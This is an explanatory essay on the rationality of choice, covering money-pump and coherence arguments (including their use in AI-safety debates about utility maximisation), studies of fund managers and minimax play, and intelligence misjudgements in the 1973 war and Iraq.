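Most people preferred the certain gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second, and 73% chose both. Adding the two decisions together shows what is wrong with that combination.

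| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain and gamble on the loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain and certain loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The popular pair is $10 worse in each column. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people these totals, everyone chose the better pair. The better pair has a higher expected utility for any utility function that rises with money, so no attitude to risk could justify the popular choice. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* calls this relation stochastic dominance.

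The economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker published a similar test with real money in 2009, and more than a quarter of the participants still chose the inferior pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that almost anyone who takes decisions separately will choose a dominated combination in some pair of decisions. The exceptions are people whose attitude to a gamble stays the same when someone adds a fixed sum to every prize.

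To see why, suppose a woman would accept $40 in place of an even chance of $0 or $100. She worries less about a gamble if she is sure of getting at least $1,000, so she would want at least $1,048 in place of an even chance of $1,000 or $1,100. We first offer her a choice between $41 and the smaller gamble, and she takes the $41. We then offer her a choice between $1,047 and the larger gamble, and she gambles. She now has an even chance of getting $1,041 or $1,141 in total. If she had made the opposite choices, she would have had an even chance of $1,047 or $1,147.

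The courier can lose time in the same way. Suppose that in the morning she treats a litre of fuel as worth two minutes, so she burns an extra litre to save three minutes. In the afternoon she treats a litre as worth ten minutes, so she drives eight minutes longer to save a litre. Over the day she uses the same amount of fuel as if she had refused both trades, but spends five more minutes on the road. She would not have accepted both trades if she had used the same exchange rate all day.

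### The professor and the dean

Philosophers often use a money pump to argue that inconsistent preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from 1955 in which a university dean can offer a professor three contracts.

| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

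The professor prefers a higher rank if it costs her only $500, but prefers the money if the difference is $1,000. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She pays the dean $20 to swap her original contract, A, for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less. As Gustafsson points out, losing money isn't irrational for someone who doesn't want more of it, but the argument works with anything the agent cares about.

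If the professor knows which offers are coming, she can avoid this loss. She can see that once she has B, she will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C.

However, *Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a money pump that works on people who think ahead. In the professor's case, the dean first offers to let her keep A for good if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. She could refuse everything and keep A without paying, but she knows that she would accept C at the last step because she prefers it to A. At the step before, she would therefore accept B, because she prefers it to C. So if she refuses to pay now, she will end up with B. She prefers A to B even after paying $20, so she pays the $20 to keep a contract she already has.

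The professor might reply, as Maurice did, that her outcomes are more detailed than this. She might count keeping A after paying needlessly as a separate outcome, which she ranks below B. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This is close to one of the rules Broome considered, and it requires the same judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about.

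### From money pumps to a single utility function

Some writers on AI use money pumps to predict what very capable agents will be like. They argue that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory will sometimes choose dominated options. Capable agents, they argue, will avoid this and so come to act as if they were maximising a single utility function. If so, an agent that began with several conflicting goals would end up with one objective covering all its choices.

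Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that competition may gradually favour agents that people can model as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way, because agents become poorer when they pay for a cycle of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Levine adds that reinforcement learning scores an agent by an explicit objective, but the trained agent often does not adopt that objective as its own.

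The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not establish this conclusion by itself, because it does not show that agents lose anything by violating its axioms. Gustafsson tries to show that they do. He thinks he has compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. But his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his arguments for independence and continuity assume both. If an agent can safely leave some options unranked, the case for the other axioms weakens too, although the professor's cycle remains a problem.

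Even a successful money pump argument shows only that the agent would lose in some possible situation. A professor with cyclic preferences, for example, may never meet a dean who makes the sequence of offers needed to exploit them.

### Can an agent safely leave options unranked?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent with several goals can be rational about all of them together. Suppose a woman has no preference between working as a carpenter and working as a nurse, and a small change in pay would not make her prefer either. She might swap her carpentry job for a nursing job, and later swap that for a carpentry job that is the same as the first except that it pays $20 less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her worse off.

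Thornley replies that nothing makes her accept the second swap. She can follow a rule of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. Having given up the better carpentry job, she won't take the worse one. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided she can foresee her options and her preferences are transitive.

Gustafsson's arguments rely on a principle that forbids this kind of rule. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, so a job she turned down last year should not matter now. But the rule requires much less of her than it would of the professor. To escape the dean's second scheme, the professor would have to refuse C at the last step, although she prefers it to A. The woman with the nursing job does not prefer to leave it, so her past choice only settles what her preferences left undecided.

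In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth gives a different picture of an agent with preferential gaps, comparing it to a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't swap one topping for the other. No series of trades it accepts can bring it back to a pizza it has already traded away.

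Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, with each member maximising its own utility function. He suggests that markets work similarly, because what a market will accept depends on how wealth is divided among its traders. He also hypothesises, but does not test, that people behave roughly like committees of competing subagents, which would fit the experience of having several goals.

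Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the claim that such a committee need not choose a dominated strategy. They imagine John and David, who have to share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are as likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy as to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If they agree beforehand not to use them, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

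Both gain from this agreement, and it gives the committee a complete ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the members can decide by lottery whether each gives up his veto, with odds chosen so that both still gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them, and so to become utility maximisers. They present the argument as informal and note that it assumes the members have the same beliefs about future offers.

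Petersen (2023) disputes the conclusion in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and gives a formal rule for agents that compare whole plans. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now, then picks any one that no other plan in that group beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan that foreseeably leaves it worse off, including in a wide range of cases that involve chance.

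Following a plan can make an agent appear to have preferences it lacks. Petersen imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict where it will go, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water, and it could just as reasonably have gone the other way. If the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, the rule may lead it to treat some unranked options as ranked, but Petersen proves that some options will always remain unranked.

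An agent that compares whole plans would also avoid the loss in the pizza example. It would reject using both vetoes, because using neither is better by both utility functions. It could use neither veto on these offers without ranking mushroom against anchovy in every other decision. John and David's agreement is therefore a good reason to coordinate some choices in advance, but a weaker reason to expect one utility function for everything.

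Incomplete preferences also cause a problem unrelated to money pumps. Suppose someone can't rank apples against oranges, and a second piece of either fruit is worth as much to them as the first. They have no preference between two apples and a bowl with one of each fruit, or between two oranges and the bowl, and an extra penny doesn't change this. We offer them a coin toss that gives two apples and a penny on heads, and two oranges and a penny on tails. On average, the toss gives one apple, one orange and a penny, which is better than the bowl however they weigh the fruits. So they should apparently prefer the toss to the bowl, even though they don't prefer either of its prizes to the bowl.

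*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this difficulty is general. Negative dominance is the principle that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. This principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, so an agent with such preferences must give up one or the other, even if nobody can exploit it for money.

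### A pressure towards coherence

Making preferences consistent can also make an agent do worse by its original goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that exact expected-utility maximisation takes more computation than any realistic agent has. An agent that insists on satisfying the axioms may have to maximise something simpler than its original utility function. It may then do badly by the original, so it can be better to tolerate some inconsistency.

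Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that incoherent agents face pressure to become more coherent. This pressure makes some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, so her claim is weaker than the prediction that capable agents will maximise one utility function. She is responding to the objection, based on Shah's twitching robot, that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an agent is coherent doesn't help us predict what it will do.

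Grace replies that coherence depends on what an agent wants as well as how it behaves. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the quarrelling couple to drive off eventually.

Similarly, she describes an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a more restricted membership than the one it could have had for $5. An observer could invent an objective that this sequence serves. But if the program's actual goals are a better membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions. So do its designers, and a more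 coherent competitor may replace it if they don't change it.

Grace guesses that an agent under this pressure will stay fairly close to its original preferences. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting the exact sequence of trades it has already made. An agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no such pressure, because its preferences are already coherent.

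She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had a very long time to become coherent, and many still choose inconsistently between Allais's gambles. The pressure also depends on whether the agent, or whoever controls it, can notice the inconsistency and cares enough to correct it.

### Coherence within a goal and across all goals

These arguments usually assume that an agent should bring one set of preferences to every decision. The philosopher Brian Kim rejects this assumption. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, starts from experiments in which people's preferences depend on how someone asks about them. In one, students chose between two jobs:

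- Job A: $31,500 a year and 15 days of holiday
- Job B: $36,500 a year and 5 days of holiday

Most chose B. The researchers also showed them job A beside a job with 5 days of holiday and no stated salary, and asked what salary would make the two equally attractive. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred A to B.

On the standard view these students are irrational, because their answers don't fit one coherent set of preferences. Kim objects that nobody could meet this standard. A set of preferences for every possible decision would have to cover every possible outcome, even owning a donkey in a blue hat. Limiting it to relevant outcomes doesn't help enough, because almost anything could be relevant to an ordinary decision such as how to spend a weekend. Kim thinks people aren't bound by a requirement they can't even try to meet.

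He therefore begins with coherence within a single decision. A person adopts a goal, which determines what matters for that decision and how to weigh it. For example, a badly prepared runner might resolve to do everything she can to finish a marathon without lasting injury. Given this goal, she should prefer finishing in temporary pain to stopping in good health, and stopping in good health to finishing with permanent damage. She could not have ranked these outcomes from her general concern for success and health alone. In another decision she may adopt a goal that gives health more weight, and be just as coherent.

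This standard is easy to meet, and Kim accepts that rationality requires more. In his example, a man called Steve is offered two bets with the same expected winnings, but one comes with a guaranteed flogging. If Steve's only goal is to make money, he can coherently be indifferent between them. But if he considered which goal to adopt, he would choose one that also took account of pain. Steve is therefore irrational to have settled for his goal, even though he pursues it rationally.

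A person can also choose goals inconsistently across decisions. A student might think about saving money when she chooses between the jobs, and about travelling when she names a salary. Each answer may serve the goal she has in mind, but she has no consistent way of evaluating jobs. Kim calls such people "flip-floppers". The courier who changed her exchange rate at lunchtime is also one. She served the goal she had in each half of the day, but wasted five minutes over the whole day.

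It is less clear when an agent ought to step back from a decision and examine its goals. It could always ask whether it had a good reason for choosing them, then whether that reason was good, and so on. Kim doubts that rationality requires anyone to continue indefinitely and suggests that some goals, such as being a good son, can justify their own adoption. Losing money seems to be enough to make people step back. Preference reversals disappear when experimenters put people through a money pump, and Kim attributes this to people having to consider how their separate choices fit together if they want to stop losing money.

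## Do people who choose well in one area choose well in others?

Investors who are good at choosing which shares to buy can be bad at choosing which to sell, even though both decisions need a forecast of how a share will perform and serve the same objective, a higher return on the portfolio. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) found that professional investors bought with skill but would have done better by choosing at random which shares to sell.

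### Professional investors who buy well and sell badly

The study covers 783 portfolios, worth $573 million on average, from January 2000 to March 2016. Most of the managers ran the portfolio for a single client, such as a pension fund. In total, the managers made 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. On average, they beat their benchmarks (usually a broad market index) by about 2.6% a year.

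The researchers compared each trade with a random one that the manager could have made instead. Instead of buying a particular share, the manager could have put the money into a random share already in the portfolio. Instead of selling a particular share, the manager could have kept it and sold a random other one. The expected return on a random pick is the average return of the shares in the portfolio, so the scores are:

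- value of a purchase = return on the share bought − average return on the shares held
- value of a sale = average return on the shares held − return on the share sold

Suppose a manager needs cash and holds three shares that will return 2%, 6% and 10% over the next year. Selling one at random gives up 6% on average. Selling the one that returns 10% scores −4 percentage points against that average. A comparison with the market index would be less useful, because these managers could sell only what they owned.

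After adjusting for differences in risk, the researchers found that purchases beat the random alternative by 1.16 percentage points over the following year, while sales trailed it by 0.80 points. They also tried ten other versions of the comparison, including some that left out small companies or matched shares by their past returns. Across all the versions, purchases beat the random alternative by 0.46 to 1.45 points, and sales trailed it by 0.49 to 1.04 points.

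A manager who knew nothing about selling would do about as well, on average, as one who sold at random, and so would score about zero. These managers did worse, so they must have followed some rule that tended to make them sell shares worth keeping. They were over 50% more likely to sell a share if its recent return was among the best or worst in the portfolio than if it was in the middle. Among these extreme performers, they tended to sell small positions, often ideas they had begun to develop and then neglected. Much of the loss came from these sales. Past returns had almost no effect on what the managers bought.

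Akepanidtaworn and colleagues tested whether the managers sold badly because they lacked skill or because they were not paying attention. They compared sales of shares on the day the company announced its earnings with sales on other days. Companies fix these dates in advance, and the news makes managers look closely at shares they already own. Sales on announcement days did 1.54 points better over a year than sales on other days, and beat random selling by 0.79 points. Purchases on announcement days beat random buying by a similar 0.84 points, and did not perform detectably differently from purchases on other days. Managers who simply couldn't judge what to sell should have sold about as badly on announcement days as on any other, so the improvement suggests that inattention was part of the problem.

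The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the estimate of 1.54 has a standard error of 0.80. Announcements also bring new information, which could make selling easier even for a manager who was already paying attention, but managers who were buying had the same information and their purchases did not improve. A fixed lack of skill would not explain why the quality of a manager's sales varied over time. The sales trailed random selling by almost 1.8 points in the periods when the manager was most inclined to sell extreme performers, but did not trail it when the same manager was least inclined to do so.

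Professionals may neglect selling because they are more interested in buying. One told the researchers that selling is "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". The usual performance reports also make poor purchases easier to spot than poor sales, so managers get little feedback on what their sales cost. Amateurs seem to have the opposite problem. Barber and Odean found in 2008 that eye-catching shares influence what amateurs buy more than what they sell. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues point out that those amateurs held shares in only about four companies each, so they could consider all of them before selling, but had to choose from the whole market when buying. The professionals held shares in about 78 companies and researched carefully before they bought anything.

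Buying and selling have the same objective if we score both by the portfolio's return. But managers also want to win and keep clients, and a good story about a new investment helps them do that. Some of the attention they give to buying may serve their own objective rather than the client's. This can't be the whole explanation, because clients also look at past returns, which bad selling lowers.

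### Do soccer players randomise as well with cards?

The managers did both tasks in the same job. People may find it harder to use a skill in a new setting, and economists have argued about whether professional soccer players can do so.

A kicker who always shoots penalties to the left will soon face goalkeepers who always dive that way. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerns games like this, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It implies that each player has a strategy that limits how much even the best opponent can win. That strategy is often to choose at random, in particular proportions.

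For example, suppose a hider and a seeker each play a red or a black card. The seeker always wins if both cards are black, wins half the time if both are red, and never wins if the colours differ. If the hider plays red two thirds of the time, the seeker wins a third of the rounds with either card: 2/3 × 1/2 with red, or 1/3 × 1 with black. If the hider plays red only half the time, a seeker who always plays black wins half the rounds.

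When both players follow minimax, every option they use should succeed equally often, and nobody should be able to predict a player's next choice from the previous ones. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found both patterns in penalty kicks from professional matches.

In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) then asked professional players and college students to play two games in a laboratory. The first gave each player two options and had the same formal structure as a penalty kick. The second, designed by the game theorist Barry O'Neill, gave each player four options and was new to everyone. The professionals played very close to minimax in both games, and the students did not. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the professionals had transferred their skill from the field to the laboratory.

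Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, ran similar games with other people and got a different result. The first game, Hide and Seek, used red and black cards, and minimax required each player to play red 67% of the time. The second, O'Neill's game, used one card of each suit, and minimax required playing diamonds 40% of the time and each other suit 20%. Each pair played 150 rounds and swapped roles halfway through.

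The subjects included 46 students, 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American professional soccer teams, including a trainer and a youth player. The poker players seemed especially likely to do well, because good poker requires unpredictable bluffing. Eleven of them had won a major tournament.

In Hide and Seek, the students played red 61% of the time and the poker players only 56%. In the simple game above, a hider who played red 56% of the time would lose 44% of the rounds, instead of a third, to a seeker who always played black. More than half of the students and poker players deviated significantly from the minimax proportions. Group averages were closer to minimax in O'Neill's game, but many individuals were still far from it. In one of the two roles, 63% of the soccer players used some card at least 10 percentage points too often or too rarely.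 Only 5% of the professionals in the earlier experiment were off by that much.

A player who expects a predictable opponent should depart from minimax to exploit the pattern. To test whether this explained the results, Levitt and colleagues had 21 of the poker players face a computer that began with minimax and then adapted to their habits. They told the players that the computer would exploit any departure from correct play. The players still departed from it, so expecting predictable opponents can't be the main reason they did so.

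Another 13 poker players faced a computer that chose every card equally often and never adapted. In O'Neill's game they won 57.5% of the rounds, and 12 of the 13 beat the computer, but the best possible reply would have won 62.5% on average. In Hide and Seek they won only 50.9%. So they could exploit a weak opponent to some extent, but they missed a good deal of what they could have won.

Levitt and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the professionals did not connect the card games with anything they did at work. They asked 12 of the soccer players whether the game reminded them of any other, and none mentioned penalty kicks. They asked the other 20 directly whether it was comparable to penalties. Five said it was and nine said it was somewhat comparable, while the rest saw no similarity or had not thought of it until then. Most professionals rarely take a penalty in a match,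 and 44% of those asked about their strategy said they always did the same thing, such as kicking to the left, so some of them may have had no randomising skill to transfer.

The two experiments also differed in several ways that could matter:

- The earlier players had 200 rounds in one role, while the later ones had 75 in each of two roles.
- The earlier experiment took place in a university laboratory, with screens to hide the backs of the cards. The later one took place in locker rooms, without screens.
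- The Americans played against their own teammates, and there were too few goalkeepers to put one in every pair.
- The earlier professionals played for Spanish teams.

Nobody has shown which of these differences, if any, produced the different results. It is also unclear how well the Spanish professionals played. In O'Neill's game, their overall proportions were 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4%, which is closer to the ideal than players following minimax would usually get by chance. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, re-examined the data and found that the professionals' proportions changed during the session. A player who plays 50% diamonds in the first half and 30% in the second averages the ideal 40%, but an opponent who notices the change can exploit both halves.

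The evidence from real matches has weaknesses too. Kovash and Levitt warn in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* that many studies of real competition used samples too small to detect departures from minimax. Professional tennis players win about equally often with serves to either side, but an early study of major tournaments found that they switch sides too often. A later study with more matches did not find excessive switching.

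These experiments give little reason to expect experts to perform well in an unfamiliar version of a task. Levitt and colleagues mention similar results for auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the value most, so careless bidders tend to pay too much. Harrison and List found that professional bidders do not constantly make this mistake in their own markets, but often make it when an experimenter puts them in an unfamiliar role.

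### Is consistency a general trait?

People might still differ in a general ability to make decisions, even if particular skills are hard to transfer. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) looked for such an ability by testing whether consistency in a simple task predicts success outside it.

In the study, 1,182 Dutch adults from an online panel each made 25 decisions. In each decision, a person divided points between two accounts, and the computer was equally likely to pay out either one. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from decision to decision. In one decision, for example, a person could have 50 points in the first account, 100 in the second, or a mixture in between. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random and paid €0.25 for each point in the winning account.

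The researchers scored consistency with Afriat's efficiency index, on which 1 means a single utility function could explain all of a person's choices. The average was 0.881. High-income people scored about 0.03 higher than low-income people, and the young scored about 0.05 higher than the old. Differences by education and sex were smaller.

They then compared each household's wealth with the score of the person who handled its finances. In their main sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, age and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 15% to 19%. The link barely weakened when the researchers also adjusted for the household's income in earlier years.

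This is better evidence for a general ability than a correlation between two similar puzzles would be, because a household's wealth depends on many different decisions over many years. But the study can't rule out other causes. For example, people who answer survey questions carefully might also keep careful accounts without being better at weighing risks. Wealth is also only one objective. A couple who retire early or give away most of their money may have decided well by their own standards and still count as a poor result in this analysis.

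People's consistency scores were almost unrelated to how much risk they wanted to take. The correlation with the researchers' measure of risk-taking was only 0.11. Someone who strongly disliked risk could be perfectly consistent by dividing the points almost equally every time, and so could someone who didn't mind risk and always put everything in whichever account offered more.

A high score does not mean that someone chose well, either. Suppose a person puts every point in the first account in all 25 decisions. A utility function that counts only the first account fits these choices perfectly, so the score is 1. But when the options are 50 points in the first account or 100 in the second, this person chooses an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100. Nobody who wants more money should do that, whatever their attitude to risk. Only 29 people almost always chose the same account,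 but milder versions of this pattern were common.

To measure these mistakes, Choi and colleagues took each person's choices, added a copy with the two accounts swapped, and calculated the index again. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, someone who cares only about money should be willing to make the swapped choices too. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The lower figure depends on the assumption that people care how much they win, not which account it comes from.

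### Which departures from standard theory go together?

If there were a general tendency to choose badly, people who depart from standard economic theory in one way should tend to depart from it in others. In *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors*, Dean and Ortoleva (2019) measured 11 behaviours in 190 laboratory subjects. The behaviours, listed in an earlier version called *Is it All Connected?* (2015), include impatience, dislike of small risks, the pattern Allais found in choices between gambles, and behaviour in games that require trust.

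Some of these behaviours were strongly related. People who were averse to losses also tended to show the endowment effect, which means asking more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. People who disliked gambles with unknown odds also tended to dislike compound lotteries, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery. Most measures of attitudes to risk and to time were also related. But the results supported only some of the theories that attribute several behaviours to a single cause.

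*Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2022) took the same approach with a much broader group, measuring 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans through a survey that offered rewards. The correlations between the behaviours had a clear and relatively simple structure.

Such patterns help predict one behaviour from another, but they are not necessarily signs of general irrationality. Loss aversion and the endowment effect, for example, may be the same attitude seen in two tasks, because someone who minds losing a mug more than they would enjoy gaining one will ask a high price for a mug they own. Some of the behaviours may also not be mistakes, since a person who dislikes risk or prefers to have money sooner may be pursuing their own objective well.

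Weak correlations are hard to interpret too, because a short test measures an attitude imprecisely. If the errors in two tests are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If two attitudes have a true correlation of 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only 0.3. A researcher who ignored measurement error would conclude that the attitudes were much less closely related than they are. Asking each question more than once helps to correct this, just as it helps to separate real cycles of preference from slips.

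Even a reliable correlation between two laboratory tasks does not show that people have the same attitude to risk outside the laboratory. A person can avoid risk in a game for small sums and take large risks with a business, perhaps because the business offers independence as well as money. An observer would have to know what else the person wanted from each choice before concluding that their attitude to risk had changed.

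### Skill, attention or a different objective?

Suppose a courier plans excellent routes but always pays too much for fuel. She may be bad at comparing prices, perhaps because some stations advertise discounts that are hard to work out. She may be able to compare them but never think to do so. Or she may know exactly what she is paying and prefer the stations with good coffee. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, even though her fuel bill is the same.

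| Why she pays too much | What should lower her fuel bill |
|---|---|
| She can't compare the prices | Practice, or an app that does it for her |
| She doesn't think about prices | A reminder when the tank is low |
| She wants the coffee | Letting her keep part of what she saves |

Earnings announcements worked much like the reminder. They did not train the fund managers or change their pay, but the managers still sold better. Warning the poker players about the computer was also a kind of reminder, but it did not bring their play close to minimax. They earned $1 for each round they won, so they had some reason to try. This suggests that they lacked skill at this particular game, though $1 may not mean much to someone who wins over $100,000 a year at poker.

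The soccer players' failure is harder to explain. They may not have known how to randomise with cards, or may not have cared much about a game against teammates in a locker room. Offering some of them much larger prizes would help separate these explanations. If their play improved, at least part of the problem was how much they cared or how hard they were thinking. If it didn't, practice would be the next thing to try.

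The explanations can also overlap. A courier who cares more about coffee than fuel has little reason to look at fuel prices, and after years of not looking she may be slow at comparing them. If her employer offers her a share of the savings, she will immediately want to spend less on fuel, but she may need time to become good at it.

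## Why do judgements that an adversary is rational or irrational go wrong?

Governments often have to explain why a rival acts in ways that harm it, much as the employer has to explain the courier's fuel bill. The rival may have a goal they haven't considered, believe something false, or be deciding badly. The employer can change the courier's pay and see what happens, but officials usually have to act before they can run a similar test, and the rival may be trying to mislead them.

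In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling describes rationality as "a collection of attributes" and warns against treating it as a single scale on which every decision-maker has a place. Decision-makers may have inconsistent values, calculate badly, fail to receive messages or let chance influence what they do. A decision can also look irrational because several people with different values made it together. Schelling's examples include Hitler, the French parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor, who may all have been irrational, but in different ways. A parliament may act erratically because its members disagree, and a radar crew may fail because a warning doesn't get through.

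These differences matter to anyone who wants to influence an adversary. A clearer warning may help if the adversary missed the last one, but it won't deter someone who heard the threat and doesn't mind the punishment.

Schelling suggests that for some purposes we can model a neurotic person, who suppresses conflicting goals instead of reconciling them, as two rational parties with different values. The parties decide jointly by a partly random vote, and communication between them works better in one direction than the other. Like the members of Wentworth's pizza committee, each is consistent even if the whole is not. The same model could describe a government that signs a trade agreement when its ministers get their way and masses troops the next day when its generals do. But a model with two sets of values and an element of chance can fit almost any behaviour, so an analyst needs separate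 evidence that the two parties exist.

An adversary can also gain by being unable to respond sensibly to threats. Schelling points out that a victim of extortion could protect himself by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques, because no threat can then produce a signature. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who dare not pay, so the law could protect the people it seems to treat cruelly. An observer who sees a rival give up options therefore can't assume that the rival has miscalculated.

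### Egypt's unwinnable war

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, which had captured territory from both in 1967. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, blamed military intelligence for clinging to an assumption known as "the conception". Under this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its air force, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

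This reasoning makes sense if Egypt would fight only when it had a good chance of winning. Israeli analysts then used it to explain away the forces of unprecedented size that Egypt and Syria had gathered along the front lines. They decided that Syria was preparing to defend itself and that Egypt was holding an exercise, as it had in the past. Their confidence began to weaken on 5 October, yet they still rated the probability of war as "low" or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, the director of military intelligence warned that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

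Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was seeking a political result. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history for the CIA, explains that attacking Israel in 1973 may have been irrational on purely military grounds but rational as a way to restore Arab prestige, or to make other countries intervene and press for a settlement that favoured the Arab side. This fits Schelling's definition of winning a conflict as gaining by one's own values rather than doing better than the adversary.

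Suppose Sadat valued a favourable settlement at 10 and continued stalemate at 0, and put the harm from a war at 4, whoever won it. If p is the chance that a war leads to a settlement, attacking is worth 10p − 4 to him. He should attack if p is above 0.4 and he sees no better way to get a settlement. Egypt's chance of defeating the Israeli army matters only if it affects p.

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state at the time, later acknowledged the mistake. He wrote that the Americans' definition of rationality had left no room for starting "an unwinnable war to restore self-respect". Marginal Revolution's *Rationality and war* (2005) reproduces the passage from a history of the war.

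However, declassified documents show that American analysts had considered something very similar. According to Penney, an intelligence estimate of May 1973 said that Sadat might be tempted to fight in order to force the United States to act. It added that if Egypt did attack, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences", not because it expected any military gain. Yet a CIA bulletin published on the day the war began said that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt.

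The analysts had identified a plausible objective, but they could not predict from it what Sadat would do. His threats were consistent both with preparing for war and with trying to revive diplomacy, as the May estimate noted. If he wanted a settlement, a bluff might get him one without the losses of a war. He had threatened war many times in the previous two years, and had called 1971 the "year of decisions" but made no major decision that year.

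The Americans also made mistakes that had nothing to do with Sadat's aims. They relied on Israel to know when it was in danger, and assumed that Arab armies were too poor at modern warfare to achieve surprise. The CIA was reorganising and had just lost several of its most knowledgeable Middle East analysts. A mistaken view of Egypt's objective therefore explains the Israeli failure better than the American one.

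### Whom was Saddam Hussein trying to deceive?

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, claiming that its president, Saddam Hussein, was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The investigators who searched the country afterwards concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of their official report, that Iraq's capability had essentially ended in 1991. But Saddam had obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, even though economic sanctions on Iraq could not be lifted without their approval. American analysts took this as a sign that he had something to hide.

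Charles Duelfer, who led the investigation, gives a different explanation in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). He says Saddam told his interrogator that he had been deliberately ambiguous about the weapons to deter Iran. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives. He needed to convince the inspectors that the weapons were gone, but doing so would also have shown Iran that Iraq was weak.

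This policy seems less reckless given what Saddam believed about the United States. *Regime Strategic Intent* reports that he did not expect an invasion, because he thought Americans feared casualties and had already achieved their aim of a military presence in the region. He expected any American attack to resemble the four-day bombing campaign of 1998. On this account, American analysts judged his behaviour against the danger of an American invasion, while he was judging it against the danger from Iran.

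Historians who have studied captured Iraqi records doubt that Saddam was bluffing. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, says scholars have found no evidence of such a strategy in millions of pages. An Iraqi general who had described it as "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew the claim and said reports in Western media had influenced him. In the late 1990s, Saddam told his leadership in a closed meeting that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". Iraq had also spent a decade telling the world it had none.

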